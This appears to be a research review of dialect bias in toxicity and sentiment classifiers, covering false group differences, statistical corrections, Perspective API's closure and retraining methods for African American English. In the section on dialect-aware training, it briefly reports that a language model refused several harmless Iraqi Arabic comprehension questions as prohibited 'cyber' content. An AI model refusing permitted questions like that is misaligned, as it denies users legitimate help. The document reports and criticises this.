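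Meta's growing use of large language models as reviewers in 2026 could undo some of the progress on Arabic, because routing posts to moderators who know Palestinian Arabic helps only if a person makes the decision. A language model might read the dialect better than a moderator who doesn't know it, or it might repeat the old errors faster. Meta has closed the item on dialect routing and called its December 2025 update on BSR's recommendations its final one, so that series of reports won't show which happens.

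## How biased scores distort research on political speech

Unlike platforms, which act on single posts, researchers mostly count posts, for example to compare how hostile two parties' supporters are or to test whether a debate has become nastier since the last election. If a classifier makes mistakes equally often on both groups' posts, the totals will be wrong, but the more hostile group will still score higher. But if it makes more mistakes on one group's posts, it can show a difference where none exists.

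### False differences between groups

Suppose two groups of users each post 10,000 messages, of which 500 are hostile, and a classifier catches 400 of those 500 in each group. Its false positive rate is 5% for the first group and 15% for the second, so it also flags 475 of the first group's 9,500 harmless messages and 1,425 of the second group's, for totals of 875 and 1,825. A researcher who counts every flagged message as hostile will report hostility rates of 8.75% and 18.25%. Both figures are above the true rate of 5%, and the second group appears more than twice as hostile as the first.

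Collecting more posts only makes the false finding look more certain, because a significance test only rules out chance and this gap isn't due to chance. The error can also affect a study that never compares groups. If the second group writes 20% of the posts about an election in January and 50% in October, the overall flagged rate rises from 10.65% to 13.5% even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The researcher would conclude that the campaign had made people more hostile.

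Unequal errors can also hide or reverse a real difference, as when Perspective scored PBS as more toxic than MSNBC. If the second group posted nothing hostile, the classifier would still flag 15% of its messages. It would flag the same share of the first group's messages only if 13.3% of those messages were hostile.

A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. The flagged posts are the hostile ones that the classifier catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

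flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

This is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5% for the first group and (18.25 − 15) / (80 − 15) = 5% for the second.

The correction works only with error rates measured separately for each group. A researcher who knew only the average false positive rate, 10%, would get −1.8% for the first group and 11.8% for the second. The first figure is impossible, and the correction would widen the gap between the groups from 9.5 percentage points to 13.6. Counts of abuse by target also need separate error rates, since Nakka found that Perspective's performance varied with a legislator's race and gender.

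The rates also have to be precise. If an auditor measured the second group's false positive rate as 13% instead of 15%, the corrected hostility rate would be 7.8%, and at 17% it would be 2.0%. Measuring a rate of 15% to within two points takes about 1,200 harmless posts from that group. Few audits of AAE have close to that many, which is one reason nobody can simply correct the correlation that Dorn and colleagues found between predicted anger and the African American share of a neighbourhood.

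### Errors inside a regression

Many researchers put a classifier's output into a regression, where the effect of its errors is harder to see. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) demonstrated this with 448,000 comments from news sites, which people had labelled for toxicity and for whether they disclosed a race or ethnicity. Perspective's output matched the toxicity labels 92% of the time. But it wrongly flagged comments that disclosed a race or ethnicity more often than others, though the correlation was only 0.12.

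Even so, it was enough to change the results. When the researchers predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure using Perspective's scores, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. This false effect disappeared when they used the human labels. When they instead predicted identity disclosure from toxicity and likes, Perspective's errors hid a direct relationship between likes and disclosure that appeared with the human labels.

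The 92% figure probably overstates Perspective's accuracy. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) reports that Perspective's developers had used this collection of comments to train and validate it. Its accuracy on unfamiliar political posts may well be lower.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that classification errors can bias a regression estimate in any direction if the model has more than one predictor or if the errors depend on who is writing. Many researchers believe that errors can only weaken a relationship, so that any effect they find must be real, but this holds for a simple linear regression with one predictor and random errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that had used trained text classifiers. Most (85%) reported measures of accuracy such as precision or recall, but only one used a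 method to correct for the errors.

### German text on Perspective

The two groups above are invented, but *Toxic Bias* measured a similar problem in Perspective. It compared Perspective's scores for 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with the scores for their machine translations into English. The median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero. These comparisons are between separate languages, so they aren't evidence about dialects.

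A small shift in scores can greatly change how many tweets exceed a removal threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English. Across the thresholds the researchers tried, the median excess was about 430%, which they summarise as four times more tweets.

Translation software might omit or soften swearwords, which would lower the English scores. To check, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and found a similar gap. They then compared the German and English summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages, and the German ones again scored higher. A few exact scores also came up unusually often among tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. However, nobody labelled the vaccine tweets by hand, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false positive rate for either language.

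The problem is poor calibration. A given score should imply the same chance of toxicity wherever it appears. *Toxic Bias* lists earlier research that this fault could affect, including a comparison that found QAnon messages on Telegram to be more toxic in German than in English. That finding may be right, but Perspective's scores can't establish it. In other languages, Perspective can make the opposite error and score abuse too low. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

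They also question whether the scores are calibrated within a single language. Jigsaw presents a score as a probability, but it normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. If the score is right for such a dataset, the odds that a comment scoring 0.8 is toxic are 4 to 1. In a discussion where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score are 19 times lower, so the chance that the comment is toxic is about 17%. Researchers therefore can't treat an average score as the rate of hostility in a discussion.

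### Sentiment and stance

Researchers often use sentiment to measure stance, the writer's position on a particular subject, but even an accurate sentiment score can misrepresent stance. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a positive sentiment and a negative stance towards Trump.

Felmlee and colleagues scored tweets about the 2017 Women's March with VADER and read positive scores as approval. In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe (2023) labelled 20,000 of those tweets by hand and trained a classifier to detect stance. The classifier detected far more support for the march than VADER's scores implied. Many supporters had written angrily about what they were protesting against, and a tweet in negative language was more likely to support the march than to oppose it.

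The gap was widest in tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court. People on both sides were angry, some about the allegation of sexual assault and others about the delay it caused, so the correlation between sentiment and stance was only 0.03. A classifier trained on sentiment detected sentiment with an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1, but did little better than guessing on stance. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. When Bestvater and Monroe used the classifier's output to measure support for Kavanaugh, they found no relationship between support and political ideology, although the hand labels showed a strong one.

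Training the same kind of model on stance labels raised its F1 score for stance to 0.94, while a better sentiment classifier would not have helped. *Stay Tuned* notes that later researchers have improved stance detection by training language models further on labelled examples. Sentiment is also a weak measure for political text because much of that text has no strong tone. According to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), neutral posts dominate even in activist sources, because activists spend much of their time reporting events.

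Bestvater and Monroe did not examine dialect, but dialect errors could add to the confusion between sentiment and stance. VADER gives "that law ain't never been good for us" a mildly positive score. A researcher who mistook that score for a measure of stance would count the writer as a supporter of the law because VADER mishandled the grammar.

### A second measure for tweets by Congress

Researchers often guard against biased scores by repeating an analysis with a different classifier. In *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) did this for 3 million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2017 and 2022. Motte used Perspective for the main score and the large language model DeepSeek-V3 as the second classifier, labelling tweets as toxic or not. The prompt told the model to flag language that breaks the norms of civil political debate, but not civil criticism,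 even if strongly expressed. Motte chose DeepSeek-V3 because it matched human labels best among five language models.

The main results were similar with either measure, so they are unlikely to depend on Perspective's broad definition of toxicity or on its misclassifying polite disagreement as rudeness. Toxic tweets received about 17% more likes than other tweets, and a representative's support rose by 2.4 percentage points in the week after an unusually toxic day.

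However, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make. SpanEmo and GPT-4o-mini are very different programs, yet both found too much anger in AAE tweets. If Perspective and DeepSeek-V3 both score AAE too high, they will agree and both be wrong. Human labels can expose these shared mistakes if the annotators know the dialect and the researcher calculates the errors for each dialect separately.

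Two classifiers can also produce similar overall results while disagreeing about many individual tweets. Motte counted a tweet as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.26, which fewer than 5% did. Of the tweets DeepSeek-V3 labelled, it classed 7.3% as toxic. If the tweets it labelled were typical of the whole collection, at least three in ten of its toxic tweets fell below Perspective's threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective with human labels for incivility in congressional tweets. Perspective's F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were correct.

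Motte's result about likes is partly protected from this bias because it comes from comparing tweets by the same politician in the same week. If Perspective scores everything a politician writes too high by the same amount, the error cancels out. The error remains if a politician writes some tweets in AAE and others in MAE. Motte's comparisons between politicians, including those by race, are more exposed to this bias because a politician's usual style directly affects the result.

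Repeating an analysis with a second classifier is a weaker check if both classifiers learned from the same labels. Hanley and Durumeric built their own toxicity model to study 89.6 million tweets by politically engaged users, and got similar results when they repeated several analyses with Perspective. But they trained their model on comments that Perspective's developers had also used, so both models could have learned the same annotators' mistakes.

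Some researchers check Perspective by hand instead. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) had two annotators label 100 randomly chosen TikTok videos as toxic or not (Appendix H). This is a sensible test of overall accuracy, but 100 videos are too few to compare groups. If the sample happened to include ten harmless videos in AAE, a classifier with a false positive rate of 15% would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them.

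### Unannounced updates and the closure of Perspective

Even a carefully measured error rate goes out of date when a company changes its model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings, to measure how much Perspective had changed. In the original scores, from 2020 or earlier, 21,744 of the openings counted as toxic. In February 2023, only 11,676 of the same openings did, and the average score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19.

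The dataset's makers took equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of Perspective's scores, which may explain part of this fall. The top range probably included many sentences that the old model had scored too high, and almost any new model would score those lower. The average score of ordinary political posts may therefore have changed less. The researchers also found changes over much shorter periods. When they rescored text in HELM, a public comparison of language models that was then about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity.

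Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest changes, and Jigsaw had warned that it could not notify users of every update. If a team scored posts from the 2018 and 2022 US midterms, each set in the year of its election, it could mistake the effect of an update in between for a change in how people argue. An update could also widen or narrow the gap in scores between dialects. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all their texts at the same time and to publish the date.

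Researchers will soon be unable to follow that advice because Perspective is closing. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026. In the spring, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) were still using Perspective to measure toxicity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

Perspective's closure will affect a wide range of research. In their survey, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Fifty used it to measure online discussion, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. The other 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention, so a long post that begins politely and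 ends in abuse could get a low score.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Where a dataset includes human labels, anyone can still use these scores to calculate error rates and see how they change with the threshold. But the release contains only scores and record numbers, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

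After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new text with it. Auditors won't be able to run it on an AAE translation of an old test set, change one word to see what raised a score, or test it on newly collected tweets with better labels. They also won't be able to find out why it made its mistakes unless Jigsaw releases the model and its annotation records, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked. Many early results, including those of Sap and colleagues, already couldn't be reproduced exactly because Jigsaw has since changed the model. Audits of Detoxify are easier to repeat because anyone can keep a copy of the version they tested.

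### Correction with a hand-labelled sample

The closure doesn't stop researchers from correcting their own studies, as long as they have kept the posts and the scores. They can label a random sample of the posts by hand and use it to estimate the classifier's errors on that particular collection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a version of this called design-based supervised learning. It has four steps:

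1. Draw a random sample in which every post has a known chance *π* of selection, and have experts label it.
2. Train a model to predict the experts' labels from the classifier's score and other information about each post.
3. Give every post a corrected value, *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*). Here *g* is the model's prediction, *Y* is the expert's label (1 for hostile, 0 for harmless), and *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the post and 0 if not.
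4. Use the corrected values in place of the classifier's output in the average or regression.

A post without an expert label simply keeps its prediction. For a labelled post, the formula measures how wrong the prediction was and multiplies the error to stand for the posts that nobody labelled. (To avoid overconfidence, the model in step 2 never learns from the post it is predicting.)

Suppose experts label 400 of the 10,000 posts in the second group from the earlier example, so *π* is 0.04 and each labelled post stands for 25. On average, the sample contains 57 harmless posts that the classifier flagged and 4 hostile ones that it missed. In the simplest version, *g* is 1 if the classifier flagged the post and 0 if it didn't. Each false alarm in the sample then gets a value of 1 + 25 × (0 − 1), or −24, and each missed post gets 25. The values for all 10,000 posts add up to 1,825 − (25 × 57)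 + (25 × 4) = 500, or 5% of the posts, which is the true rate.

The method doesn't need an accurate classifier, because random selection ensures that the sample's errors represent those in the whole collection. Egami and colleagues tested this on a toxicity dataset with a language model that was right only 57% of the time. The share of toxic texts estimated from the model's labels alone was off by 35 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed almost all of that bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of trials. In a simulated regression that used 90% accurate labels without the correction, the intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

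Most of the work is in the labelling, and a poor classifier reduces it very little. In the example, hand labels alone would measure the second group's hostility to within about 2.1 percentage points. Adding the classifier would narrow this margin only to about 2.0, provided step 2 estimates a proper probability. Using the classifier's raw verdicts would widen it to 3.6, because only 16 of the 73 flagged posts in the sample are hostile. The toxicity test gave a similar result, with a typical error of 4.9 points for the correction and 5.0 for hand labels alone.

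Comparing groups takes far more labels. To measure the difference between the two groups to within one point, a researcher would need about 2,800 labelled posts from each group, or 16,800 judgements in total if three people read every post. Dorn and colleagues had only three annotators who spoke AAE. Sampling flagged posts more heavily could reduce the number of labels needed, as long as the researcher knows each post's chance of selection.

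The method corrects averages and regressions in which hostility is the outcome, but a moderator can't use it to decide whether a particular post is hostile. The whole collection must be available when sampling begins, so a researcher can't reuse the correction for next year's election. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer a different method that also works when hostility is a predictor, for example in a study of whether hostile posts get more replies.

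Neither method can correct errors in the hand labels. If the experts don't know the second group's dialect and mistake 5% of its harmless posts for hostile ones, the corrected rate will be 9.75% instead of the true 5%. The confidence interval will be centred on the wrong figure, and the error won't be detectable from the calculation.

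## Retraining classifiers to reduce the bias

A statistical correction can fix an average, but moderating individual posts requires a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have tried to build one by adding harmless examples to the training data, hiding dialect from the classifier, filtering or relabelling the examples, and passing AAE posts to a second classifier. The AAE experiments mostly used the Founta and Davidson tweets, which were not selected for political content, so any benefit for political posts is an extrapolation.

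### Harmless examples for single words

An early toxicity classifier at Jigsaw gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

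To weaken the association, they added harmless text containing each affected identity term until the toxic share of text with that term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the new text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 examples they checked were. They added 4,620 examples in all. By the estimate above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200.

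They trained three versions of the classifier ten times each: the original, one with the chosen examples, and a control with 4,620 random passages from articles. They then tested each version on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic. For every identity term *t* they calculated a false positive rate, FPRₜ, and added up its distances from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

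The sum was 74.1 for the original, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the version with the chosen examples. A single model's sum couldn't exceed 50, because the templates used 50 terms, so these totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average term was 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the change and 11 points away after it. The equivalent sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7. The chance of ranking an ordinary toxic comment above a harmless one barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

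Jigsaw used the method in Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model and found that the bias around words such as "gay" had shrunk but not disappeared. Dixon and colleagues had also introduced a measure of such bias, pinned AUC, but *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) showed that it can hide a known bias when some terms appear mostly in toxic comments, as they do in real data.

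The method works better for single words than for a dialect. A developer can list 50 identity terms and find harmless sentences containing each, but AAE grammar combines ordinary words such as "be" and "ain't" in particular ways. A post may also contain several dialect features that each raise its score a little. In the earlier arithmetic, one harmless dialect word added 1.35 to the log-odds of an "offensive" label. A tweet with three such words has an 86% chance of that label. If the developer removes the effect of one word, the chance falls only to 62%, so the classifier still flags the tweet.

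Wikipedia articles also contain hardly any AAE, so the developer would need another source of harmless text and people who can confirm that it is harmless. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their method depended on individual words and hoped to reduce that dependence. They did not test it on AAE, so they reported no false positive rate for the dialect.

### Hiding dialect from the classifier

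Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to keep the classifier from relying on any feature of dialect. Their neural network has an encoder *H*, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers (its internal representation), and a classifier *C*, which predicts from those numbers whether the tweet is hostile. If the numbers reveal the dialect, *C* can use it as a clue, so the system also has an adversary *D*, which is trained to predict the dialect from the same numbers.

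For a tweet *x* with hostility label *y* and dialect label *z*, training goes as follows:

1. Train *H* and *C* to predict hostility by minimising L(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*), where L measures the prediction error.
2. Train *D* to recognise the dialect by minimising L(*D*(*H*(*x*)), *z*).
3. Train *H* and *C* again, this time to minimise α × L(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*) + (1 − α) × L(*D*(*H*(*x*)), 0.5).
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.

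Because the target in step 3 is 0.5, the second term, which covers dialect, is smallest when the adversary can only guess. With the usual logarithmic error, the dialect term is 0.69 when the adversary gives AAE a probability of 50%, and 1.20 when it gives 90% or 10%. The encoder can lower this term only by removing whatever makes the adversary confident. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the dialect term had 19 times the weight of the hostility term.

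On the Founta data, the share of non-abusive AAE tweets that the classifier labeled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. One tweet it no longer mislabeled was by someone who needed "dat shower and dem calories". The researchers also ran the classifier on 20,000 AAE-aligned tweets from the Blodgett collection, which they assumed were all harmless, and the share labeled abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Overall accuracy dropped by 0.9 points, while the F1 score rose slightly. They did not report how much abuse in AAE the new classifier missed, or its false positive rate for other tweets, so the results don't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

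On the Davidson data, the same method raised the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the increase amounts to about two tweets. The method had little chance of working there because, when nearly every AAE tweet is labelled toxic, dialect predicts the label almost perfectly, and an encoder that discards dialect also discards much of the information needed to predict the label. Even on the Founta data, accuracy collapsed if training went on too long, and the adversary could always still recognise AAE to some extent.

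*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025) reports a less encouraging replication with RoBERTa, a stronger language model. The work was finished in December 2020, so it is not evidence about current models. Iftimie and Zinn first trained on equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned tweets but kept the higher share of "abusive" labels among the AAE ones. With this training data, the adversarial method barely changed the rate at which the classifier wrongly called AAE tweets abusive (8.9% before, 8.7% after). The adversary's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most runs, but this is weak evidence that the encoder had hidden the dialect. Most test tweets were White-aligned, so an adversary that answered "AAE" every time would also have scored that low.

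They then gave both dialects the same mix of labels in training. This reduced wrong "abusive" classifications of AAE tweets from 10.7% to 8.6%, but raised wrong "hateful" classifications from 1.5% to 4.4% for AAE tweets and from 2.3% to 5.8% for White-aligned tweets. The share of normal tweets that the classifier recognised had been 20 percentage points lower for AAE than for White-aligned tweets, and this gap shrank to 13.5 points. Some of that improvement came from the classifier making more mistakes on White-aligned tweets, which doesn't help people whose AAE posts are still flagged.

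### Filtering and relabelling the training data

The adversarial method does not change the training labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several methods that keep the biased labels but try to limit their effect with one that tries to change the labels. They used the Founta tweets, excluding spam, and based every classifier on RoBERTa.

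The researchers trained one version of the classifier alongside a helper model whose only input was each tweet's estimated dialect. The helper accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which made dialect less useful to the main model during training, and the researchers then removed the helper. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) had tried a related idea with BERT, adjusting the weight of each training example.

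Other versions were trained on only a third of the tweets. One filter, AFLite, discards tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that a model trained on such easy cases learns shortcuts like "this slang means abuse". Another filter tracks the model's confidence in each label during training and keeps the tweets that were hardest to classify. A random third of the tweets served as the control.

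The original classifier flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English as toxic. The helper model reduced this to 16.1%, and AFLite didn't reduce it. Keeping only the hardest third of the training data worked best of the filters, with a rate of 13.7% and a slightly better F1 score.

For relabelling, the team assumed that a tweet should have the same label in AAE and MAE. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets into MAE. If a classifier labelled the translation of a toxic-labelled tweet as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, the lowest rate in the study, and its F1 score was 91.6, down from 92.3.

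Relabelling did better than the hardest-third filter even though it left a stronger correlation between AAE and toxic labels in the data (0.35 against 0.29). This is probably because relabelling corrected particular mistakes, while a filter can only keep or delete tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the corrections and on average agreed with 84%. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 tweets were wrongly relabelled "harmless".

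The translations also removed swearwords. GPT-3 turned "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", and a swearword meaning "like" into "like". The method therefore trained the classifier to tolerate swearing in AAE as well as the dialect itself, and could make it miss a real insult that the translation had softened. Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) warns that translation can still add or hide toxicity, and that meaning is especially likely to drift in dialect.

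The same study has some of the few figures on informal register. The original classifier flagged 65% of harmless tweets that contained swearwords. A version trained to rely less on swearing cut this to 44%, but its overall F1 score dropped from 92.3 to 85.6 because swearing predicts the toxic labels in this dataset. For harmless tweets with slurs, including reclaimed ones, the share flagged stayed between 83% and 86% under every method but one. The figures suggest that the test set had only about 14 such tweets, too few to tell the methods apart.

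### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, kept the biased classifier and added a specialist one. A general BERT classifier first labels every tweet as harmless or toxic. A harmless label is final. If the label is toxic, the 2016 dialect model estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE, and if that probability is at least 0.6, the specialist classifier determines the final label.

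To build the specialist, the researchers first trained BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled tweets from African American users, so that it learned how people normally write in AAE. They then trained it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity datasets. They hoped a model familiar with the dialect would be less likely to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

The false positive rate for AAE tweets fell from 22.9% to 18.3% on the Founta data and from 30.8% to 26.2% on the Davidson data. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The share of toxic AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 0.1% to 1.6% on the Founta data and from 0.2% to 0.4% on the Davidson data. Some increase is built into the design, because the specialist classifier can clear an AAE tweet but can't flag one that the general classifier has passed.

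These improvements rest on very few tweets. The Founta test set contained 117 AAE tweets, about 17 of them labelled harmless by annotators, and the Davidson test set had about 13 harmless AAE tweets. Averaged over ten training runs, the improvement on each dataset is less than one tweet. For this reason, Halevy and colleagues also compared how often the system flagged each dialect, regardless of the tweets' labels. On the Founta data, it still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as other tweets.

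They also tested a competing method, MinDiff, which penalises a classifier for giving different scores to the two dialects. Its performance varied widely between runs. On the Founta data, its F1 score averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

The table compares the main results for AAE. The studies identified AAE differently and used different test tweets, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

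| Method | Training data | AAE false positives before | After | Change in overall F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% | +0.7 |
| Adversary | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% | +0.9 |
| Dialect-only helper | Founta | 16.8% | 16.1% | −0.1 |
| Hardest third | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% | +0.3 |
| Relabelling | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% | −0.7 |
| Specialist classifier | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.0 |
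| Specialist classifier | Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% | −0.1 |

### Rebalancing and dialect-aware training since 2025

In their 2026 audit of image-prompt filters, where NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in MAE, Kim and colleagues also ran a retraining experiment with much larger effects. They trained DistilBERT, the small language model behind NSFW-T, on their own prompts, keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying only the share in MAE. They trained the model ten times on each mix and kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set.

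When the training data contained only MAE, the false positive rate for a dialect differed from the rate for MAE by 11.5 percentage points on average. With 99.5% MAE, the difference was 5.2 points, and with 99% it was 0.1. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is roughly 42, or eight for each of the five dialects. An equal mix of all six varieties removed the difference. Detection of harmful prompts was almost identical across dialects in every version, so closing the gap had no visible downside.

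The team also tried to get more out of scarce dialect examples. When the training data was 99.5% MAE, using equal numbers of examples from each dialect and label in every batch reduced the difference from 5.2 points to 3.0. GroupDRO, which also focuses training on whichever group has the most errors, reduced it to 2.9, barely better than equal batches alone. Results varied so much between runs at this ratio that even the gain from equal batches is uncertain.

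If eight examples per dialect were enough, the remedy would need very little data, but the test was easy. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, and the best versions classified almost all of them correctly. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, so the model may have learned patterns specific to GPT-5.4's writing and might do worse on dialect written by people.

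More importantly, every dialect prompt kept the label of its MAE original, so no annotator could mistake the dialect for hostility. The Twitter datasets lack this safeguard. According to Halevy and colleagues, annotators of the Founta data labelled 84% of AAE tweets toxic, against 26% of the others. Adding more tweets labelled this way would strengthen the false association between AAE and toxicity. Rebalancing can therefore fix a shortage of dialect examples but not wrong labels, consistent with Zhou and colleagues' 2021 findings.

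Developers have also trained a moderation model on a local variety other than AAE. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses, trained on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together. On a benchmark in Singlish, the local variety of English, the classifier scored 88.1, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 64.0 and Llama Guard 4 scored 60.6.

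The local focus came with weaker performance on general English. On an English test set from OpenAI, LionGuard 2 scored 70.5 and OpenAI's service 77.1. F1 combines missed abuse with false alarms, so the results don't show whether harmless Singlish is now less likely to be removed. The team labelled the training data with the three language models that agreed best with six human annotators, and any misreading of Singlish those models share would pass into the classifier. The team also tried adding machine translations of local comments into Malay and Tamil, but dropped them because performance fell. They attribute the fall to the translator often losing the toxicity or missing the context, which is a further reason to distrust relabelling by translation.

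More training data in a dialect isn't always enough. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), training with dialect information improved MARBERTv2, an Arabic language model, but did little for simpler classifiers or for large language models given the information in a prompt. MARBERTv2's F1 score, averaged over categories, was still only 0.69 for Moroccan Arabic, compared with 0.92 for Egyptian Arabic, despite sufficient Moroccan training data. The likely reason is that the model saw little North African Arabic in its original training, before it was trained to classify harm.

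Safety training can also introduce a new dialect error. *Mizan* (2026) tested 2026 language models on Iraqi Arabic, and Claude Fable 5 refused six of 50 harmless comprehension questions as prohibited "cyber" content. It refused none in standard Arabic, and no other model refused any. Six cases are few, and a chatbot's refusal is different from a moderation label, but a question about the meaning of an ordinary Iraqi word shouldn't trigger a security filter. Compressing a large model into a cheaper classifier carries a similar risk. Jigsaw lists research by its team which found that such compressed models often have problems that are easy to miss, especially bias around identity.

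Newer work on AAE has concentrated on how language models rate writers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) train a model to give the AAE and MAE versions of a tweet the same trait scores. A developer could train a model to give both versions the same hostility score, but would need accurate pairs. Otherwise, the model would learn to score the two versions equally even where a translation had softened an insult.

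### Biased test labels and missed abuse

Biased labels can make a good remedy look bad. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 AAE posts, 500 are harmless and 500 are hostile, but the annotators labelled 200 of the harmless posts as toxic. Both classifiers flag all 500 hostile posts.

| | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 300 posts labelled harmless | 50 | 40 |
| Flags among the 200 harmless posts labelled toxic | 180 | 80 |
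| **False positive rate according to the labels** | **16.7%** | **13.3%** |
| **True false positive rate** | **46%** | **24%** |
| "Missed abuse" according to the labels | 2.9% | 17.1% |

Retraining nearly halves the true rate, but the developer sees a small improvement and an apparently serious loss of detection. Halevy and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale when they read 17 AAE tweets that their system had supposedly misclassified. They attributed six of the apparent errors to wrong labels, including five on harmless tweets that the system had rightly cleared. A retrained classifier can thus be more accurate than its score suggests, and one with an excellent score may just be repeating the annotators' mistakes.

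The dialect labels are also uncertain. Both studies used the 2016 vocabulary model to sort their test tweets by dialect. Xia's adversary was also trained on the model's labels, and Halevy's system used them to choose which tweets to send to its specialist. The model gave "Smh" an AAE probability of 0.90, so an adversary trained on its labels will teach an encoder to hide "smh", but may never learn to detect habitual "be" in a tweet without slang. The evaluation is unlikely to reveal this failure because the same model sorts the test tweets.

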